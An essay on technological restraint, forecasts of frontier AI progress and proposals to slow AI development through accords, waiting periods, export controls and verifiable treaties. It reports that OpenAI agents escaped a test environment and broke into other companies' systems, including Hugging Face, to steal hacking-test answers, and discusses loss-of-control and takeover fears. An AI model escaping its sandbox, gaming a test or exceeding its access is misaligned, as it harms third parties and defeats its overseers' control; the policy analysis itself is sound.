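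No historical case can refute the conjecture, because it sets no deadline. If nobody has built a technology after fifty years, the conjecture's defenders can reply that somebody will in two hundred. The examples in its favour are also selective, because people remember old ideas that came true and forget most of the others. Sandberg mentions Leonardo da Vinci's idea for a flying machine, which anticipated the helicopter by centuries, and Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which engineers mostly completed in 1991.

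### Technologies left undeveloped

Grace's group, AI Impacts, has collected cases that point the other way. It looks for "resisted technological temptations", in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It estimates that geoengineering would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A longer list of cases not yet investigated includes genetic engineering of humans, airships, and nuclear explosives for construction.

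The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has a list of about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which he says still need investigation. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay on Verfassungsblog, describes both delayed and abandoned technologies. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered never produced a weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons.

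Maas thinks restraint was more common than it now appears, because people remember weapons that were built better than weapons that were cancelled, and later writers may assume that a cancelled project could never have worked. This is a fair point, but a researcher looking for restraint will also collect projects that failed for ordinary reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars as more masculine, but the early electric cars also had poor batteries, and electric cars have since returned.

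The lists also mix three kinds of restraint, none of which counts against Bostrom's conjecture, because only permanently preventing a technology would. A country that abandons its own nuclear weapons programme limits the spread of a technology that others already have. A navy that stops building battleships for a decade delays new ships. The Soviet Union used more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes before stopping in 1988, so it gave up using a capability it already had.

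A fairer test would start with a list written before the outcomes were known, estimate how valuable and feasible each item was, and then see which ones never arrived and why. Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations could serve as a start. It includes human hibernation, which nobody has managed, and mining with nuclear explosives. Counting both simply as failed forecasts hides that only nuclear mining could be a case of restraint.

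### Delay and permanent prevention

An agreement can slow a technology greatly without stopping it. Suppose competitors have a 10% chance each year of developing a technology, and an agreement cuts this to 1%. The average wait rises from 10 years to 100, a great success by the standards of the six cases. But the chance that nobody develops it within a century is only 37%, and given enough time somebody almost certainly will.

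An agreement has a good chance of lasting forever only if the yearly chance that somebody develops the technology keeps falling. If that chance starts at 1% and halves every twenty years, there is a 75% chance that nobody ever develops the technology. The yearly chance might fall like this if a taboo grew stronger or a substitute removed the demand. Bostrom's argument implies that it rises instead, since better tools make every neglected technology easier to develop. If the 1% doubles every twenty years, there is an even chance that somebody develops the technology within about 35 years.

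Mirror bacteria may be the clearest test of whether efforts to hold back a technology will succeed more or less often. Making them today would require large-scale investment and major technical advances, so a few funders can hold the work back by refusing to fund it. As biologists learn to build ordinary synthetic cells, the cost is likely to fall, and more people will be able to make mirror bacteria without those funders.

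## How predictable has the progress of frontier AI been?

Anyone who wants to hold back a technology needs to estimate how quickly it will advance. Forecasters predict progress in frontier AI as they do for solar panels and weapons, by extending past trends and asking experts. Extending trends is harder for AI because it isn't obvious what to measure. Solar panels can be compared by price per watt, but the same AI model can write software and prove theorems, and no natural unit covers both.

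### What forecasters extrapolate

Most measurements of AI come from benchmarks, sets of tasks that researchers score the same way for every model. A benchmark has a short useful life because researchers can use it to distinguish between models only while the models get some of it right and some of it wrong. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam released in 2020. The best model scored 43.9% that year and 86.4% by 2023. Scores then levelled off a little above 90%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

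Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes a way to follow progress for longer by putting many tests on one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. It then finds the values that best fit a large table of results. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index.

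The other common measure is the time horizon, developed at METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

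chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, released in late 2025. The model succeeds on only about half of tasks of that length, so it is not reliable all the way up to its horizon. For 80% success, the length drops to 27 minutes. These two lengths put b at about 0.58, so the model should still complete about 28% of tasks that take a person 24 hours.

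Such a flat curve makes the horizon hard to measure. If the same model had completed 55% of the tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes, instead of 50%, its horizon would have been about 40% longer. The problem gets worse as models improve, because few of METR's tasks are long enough that the models fail them. Understanding AI reports an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the result depended heavily on how it analysed the data. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay experts to spend weeks on them, and work of that length rarely has an answer that a computer can check.

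Scores also depend on how researchers run the test. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one set of ARC puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the test software was changed. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually deleted the record of its older moves. The new version kept the reasoning and condensed the record. Comparing scores from before and after such a change would overstate progress.

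### How the forecasts fared

Forecasts from before 2025 have a mixed record. Katja Grace surveyed 352 AI scientists about 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that overall they got the pace about right. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when developers would have it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her premises held up well, but her date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

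*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It compared 89 experts with 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions about world events. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, the institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

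The writer Benjamin Todd scored a more recent set of forecasts, several of them from the institute's current panel, to which he belongs. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers the 18 months to October 2026:

| Forecast | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
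| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major unsolved mathematics problem | More than 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

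Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd's own predictions for both benchmarks in the table were higher than most but still far too low. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of an especially fast takeoff, was one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

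This is an informal scorecard, and Todd chose which forecasts to include. The errors are also related, because faster progress than expected in every area would make all of these forecasts too low. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

One of Todd's mistakes, common in forecasts of test scores, was not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Under Epoch AI's formula, equal gains in capability multiply the score by about the same factor while scores are low. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 41% during 2025. If capability had kept growing at the same rate, the formula would have given a score of about 88% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But OpenAI had announced a score of 24% just before 2025 began, and starting from that figure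 gives only about 54%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which model is used as the starting point, even with the right curve.

Forecasts made a year ahead have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluated a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 40%, was almost exactly right. The survey's forecast for simple computer tasks was 60%, while the actual score was 73%, and its forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026, made in August 2025, was lower than the survey's earlier forecast of 40% for the end of 2025.

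Simple trend methods did about as well. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on past data and chose one that predicts a model's overall rating from its release date, then its test scores from that rating. The method forecast that the best score on a software-repair test would be 87% at the start of 2026, and the actual figure was about 81%.

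Forecasters' stated ranges were often too narrow, as they had been for energy costs. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Carlini (2025) found in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* that, on one question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

### Which trend to extend

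Progress has been hard to predict partly because the trend has changed speed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one change to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% about six months later. Both changes came as companies began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the slower and faster trends, and so underestimated progress.

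The choice of trend matters because the errors compound. METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about METR's 2026 update, the doubling time had fallen to about three and a half months. Starting from a horizon of 5 hours, the slower trend would lead to 16 hours after a year and the faster one to 54. After three years, the two forecasts would differ by a factor of about 35. The post also predicted that the pace would drop again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large part of their computing power for the new kind of training and could no longer scale up that training so quickly.

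*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection to claims of acceleration in AI, which is that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. A one-dollar drop in the price of a solar panel is the same size in any year, but nobody knows whether a ten-point gain on an index represents the same improvement in 2026 as in 2023. If it doesn't, the index could show an acceleration when ability is rising steadily, or hide a real one. The objection is weaker when different measures change speed at about the same time, as they did in 2024, although these measures use similar kinds of task.

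### Inside Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR studied whether progress at Anthropic had sped up again, and whether AI was the reason. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training methods, and about 15 interviews with staff, but turned down a few of its requests for data.

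METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the pace did double, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Researchers told METR that they used the models mainly as assistants and that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

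The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, as it had in May when reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey (METR, 2026). Even accurate answers would not necessarily mean that the company was moving 12 times as fast. Kwa, who helped invent the time horizon, argues that a company can write much more code without speeding up its research much. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half deciding what to try and waiting for results. If AI made the coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, research would only double in speed.

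METR listed reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. The index relies on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to check, and METR was less sure about progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like a speed-up. But some growth rates seemed to have risen further in the most recent months.

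Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, though most of those on the project accepted the estimate of a doubling.

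### Findings that seem to disagree

A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The laboratory attributed that score to more computing power and a larger investment by the organisation.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could do a harder part of research without help. It asked them to invent a training method as good as one people had recently devised, which the models had not seen, and neither succeeded.

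METR had found something similar with a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and had made training 33 times as fast in 82 successive steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human work. It then tested six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, on improving a recent record. The best two improved it by about 1% and 1.5%, compared with the roughly 4% expected from spending the same amount on human work.

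The results of these tests are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic because the tests measure what models can do alone. A model that rarely produces a good new idea can still write the code for a researcher's idea and run fifty versions of it overnight. The tests also used publicly available models, while Anthropic's staff had stronger ones.

Google DeepMind's result is harder to reconcile with METR's, because both describe a whole company's progress but only METR found a speed-up. The two indices contain different tests, and the companies may use AI for different parts of the work. Anthropic may also have been further ahead in using AI for research, though the gap could be closing. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International.

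Both companies could also be making less progress on ordinary work than their indices suggest. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies. He finds that the length of real tasks that models at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. This supports METR's caution about applying its estimate beyond well-specified tasks.

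Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better training methods had contributed more than computing power to the growth of capabilities in recent years. This fits METR's conclusion that training compute did not cause the speed-up, and Epoch AI's earlier estimate that developers need about a sixth as much computing power each year to reach the same level. Yet Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A shortage of chips could therefore slow progress even if better methods kept reducing the computing power each training run needs.

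Kaplan's account is a reason not to predict capabilities from the size of data centres, as Cotra's method partly did. METR's finding makes it risky to extend a trend that ends in 2025. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. If the pace doubles again in the second year, they will bring six. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration within 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. If Google DeepMind's experience is more typical, the old trend may still be the best guide for other companies. A forecast for the whole field has to give some weight to each possibility, so its range is much wider than the scatter around any one trend.

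### What outsiders cannot see

The public record of AI progress consists mostly of released models. METR's analysis of Anthropic included three unreleased models that the company had finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest models, was a speed-up of 1.7 times instead of 1.9. A forecaster who relies on released models therefore misses the most recent months of progress, which matter most.

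Private methods also make progress harder for outsiders to predict. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. Anyone who overestimates the computing power will underestimate how much of the improvement came from better methods. Competitors have good reason to keep those methods secret, and a new one can change the trend before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

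In November 2026 OpenAI released some of its internal measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, tracks how well each model predicts the next piece of text after its initial training. It uses the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. This fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that the models typically gave the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. The test should still distinguish between models as they improve, because no model predicts text perfectly.

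This curve covers only the initial training, however. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although they were almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training, including the move to reasoning models, so someone watching only the curve would have missed it.

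Even when the curve is smooth, researchers cannot use it to tell what a new model will be able to do. Models with scores below 0.8 turned out to be very good at mathematics and at finding security flaws, and Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at that level. A perfect forecast of perplexity would not have helped much the AI researchers who expected a major mathematics problem to remain unsolved until about 2054.

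## Can the pace of frontier AI development be controlled?

Before 2026, most calls to slow AI came from academics and other outsiders. That year, researchers and executives at the leading companies also called for a slowdown, saying that competition made it very hard for any of them to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down before METR reported in November 2026 that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed.

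### From a staff petition to a White House accord

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, and it warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic added that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it only let the least cautious developers catch up, as quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *Anthropic Calls For Slowdown In Global AI Development*.

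On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a hacking test they were taking.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to figures quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026), about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

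On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should already be slowing the growth of their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

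1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back releases (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks*, 2026).

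On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. They committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, such as hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
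3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently.
4. A committee of the company's board oversees all of this and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single method of testing. It also does not limit the speed of development, so a company could follow all four points while developing AI twice as fast. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

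Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access, though less than Amodei's essay suggested. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Congress has not passed such a law, but Democrats take control of it in January 2027.

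### When one company slows down

Anthropic announced its own slowdown in the same essay. It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and is continuing small-scale research. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models. The company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*.

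Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may not use the model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety research if the company judges it safe. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose a new model would let researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one, but they have to keep using the old one for *W* days. In that time they do work that would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the delay is

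*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore slows progress only slightly while AI is a modest help with research, but much more as AI takes over the research. It also limits how quickly improvements can build on each other. With a 90-day wait, no more than about four generations of models a year could each help to build the next.

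Nobody outside Anthropic enforces these measures, and there is little sign that they have slowed the company's rivals. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released two frontier models in November, before it announced the delay. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, but it has also kept releasing models. This roughly matches Gan's model, in which a laboratory that slows down alone hardly slows the others.

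### Government review before release

A government can also hold back a finished model. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

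Export controls normally apply to goods and technology sent abroad, but American law can also treat giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States as an export. Such a rule can affect the whole business of a company that sells a model over the internet, because its customers come from many countries. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and offered restricted versions after officials decided that the model had abilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

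*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, argues that the administration's arrangement for testing AI models amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how the arrangement works, according to The Information. Companies therefore have to guess what would lead the government to block a model.

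The June action shows that the US government can stop the sale of a frontier model at short notice. It kept two models from customers for less than three weeks. A delay in release does not necessarily slow research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Amodei's proposals have changed in the same direction. In June, he compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and wanted the government to be able to block the release of any that failed safety tests. By November, he also wanted it to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally. A bill in Congress, GAAIA, would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors. But its current text does not force a company to follow the auditors' advice, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

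Any such law would depend on how good the tests are. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company could not game.

### Chip controls on China

Chinese companies would not have to follow a slowdown in the United States, but the US government can make it harder for them to get computing power. Frontier AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips, and most of the best ones depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment for making them.

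The limits have changed several times. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell just within the rules, which the government then tightened to cover them. In December 2025 Trump loosened the limits, saying that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip than the one it had been selling there, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. Smugglers have also brought banned chips into China, and Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and cut off this remote access, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

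The controls do seem to have hindered Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In November Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

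These figures do not show whether the controls have worked, since without them China might have caught up or might have been about as far behind. The gap also depends on how much Chinese companies learn from American models through distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

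People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers narrow the gap. Reuters reported in November that one US official described it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and American companies also use it, for example to make cheaper versions of their own models.

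If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, an American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to copy. If they could advance just as well by themselves, they would use the time to catch up. A six-week delay by all the American companies would then use up about an eighth to a quarter of an American lead of six to 12 months. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but that is at least as long as the whole lead. To get that much time without falling behind, the United States would have to slow China as well, through tighter controls or by agreement.

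### An agreement that inspectors could check

No government has yet agreed to limit frontier AI in a way that others can verify. Most proposals rely on computing power, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. Checks might work as follows:

1. Governments declare their large data centres and the chips in them. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can compare these declarations with production and sales records.
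2. Inspectors look for undeclared sites. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town and needs a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can often see.
3. Inspectors check what the declared chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are working on. The developer would also keep records of its training, and inspectors could repeat parts of the training to see whether the two matched.

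Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. Suppose a company secretly uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for forbidden training. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random and can always recognise forbidden work, the chance that they miss the training is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

A treaty limiting chips and training would share some of the features that made the naval treaty of 1922 workable, since a large data centre, like a battleship, is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. Limiting chips and training instead of capabilities could avoid part of this problem.

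But the amount of computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it falls to a sixth each year, as Epoch AI has estimated, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with about 1/200 of that in three years. A treaty that limits training compute would have to keep lowering its limit, and each reduction would cover more data centres and more ordinary uses of AI.

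Countries that accept inspection also risk revealing commercial or military secrets to the inspectors, and the United States would be giving up its lead. The hotline with China is a much smaller step. It could help the two governments share information after an accident, but it does not limit what either builds.

China's interest in an agreement is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping the export controls, and Chinese officials may see this as an offer to make the American lead permanent. A similar objection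 helped defeat the Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

### A legal ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress.

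Supporters of a ban think that slowing down accepts too much danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, says some experts think AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and others think the chance is over 90%. If engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, he argues, the authorities would close it immediately, even if the lower figure might be right. Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by saying, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*).

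Amodei believes stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI could bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that only the first reason depends on what China does. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such AI safely, or would notice in time if it could not.

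A ban also has to define something that does not exist yet. A law that prohibits only systems already beyond human control would come too late, which is presumably why the bill includes precursors. But a broad definition could cover products that people already use, as the magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. A ban on recursive self-improvement would similarly have to specify how much human involvement is enough, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. And companies beyond the reach of American courts would be unrestricted unless other countries passed similar laws.

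### Common rules, China and the leading companies

Supporters of a common rule argue that it removes the penalty for being careful, because it leaves the companies' relative positions roughly unchanged. They also think voluntary promises are too fragile, because one company that breaks its promise can put the public at risk. Companies may not be able to solve this on their own even if they all want to, since competitors who agree to limit their output can break antitrust law. This is one reason companies have asked the government for help.

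The main objection is that the rule would not bind China. Trump thinks the United States is ahead and should stay there, and he dismisses many of the warnings as being about things that won't happen. If he is right about the danger, slowing down gives up an advantage without any benefit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is also worthwhile when the hazard is small.

Rendall and colleagues reply that racing would be dangerous even for the country that expects to win. The United States might be overtaken anyway. A race could also make war more likely, because a government that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. And the winner might lose control of what it had built, in which case winning would not help it. This last argument is the most important for the dispute, because it means the leader's own progress can endanger the leader. But it persuades only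 people who think losing control is a serious possibility.

Others suspect the leading companies want rules to keep out competitors. *Skynet With A Press Office* quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying that rules made for rich companies would let them "close the club behind them". He also objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for a slowdown. He does not think the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves.

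Karpf's criticism is a reason for governments to write the rules, but a weak argument against having them. Le Pogam's is stronger, because new competitors would find it harder to pay for testing, audits and secure data centres. But Amodei's proposals apply only to companies that build models at or near the frontier, so they would not cover most start-ups. The waiting period would also hold back the company with the best new model more than those behind it, so it would be a poor way for a leader to protect its position.

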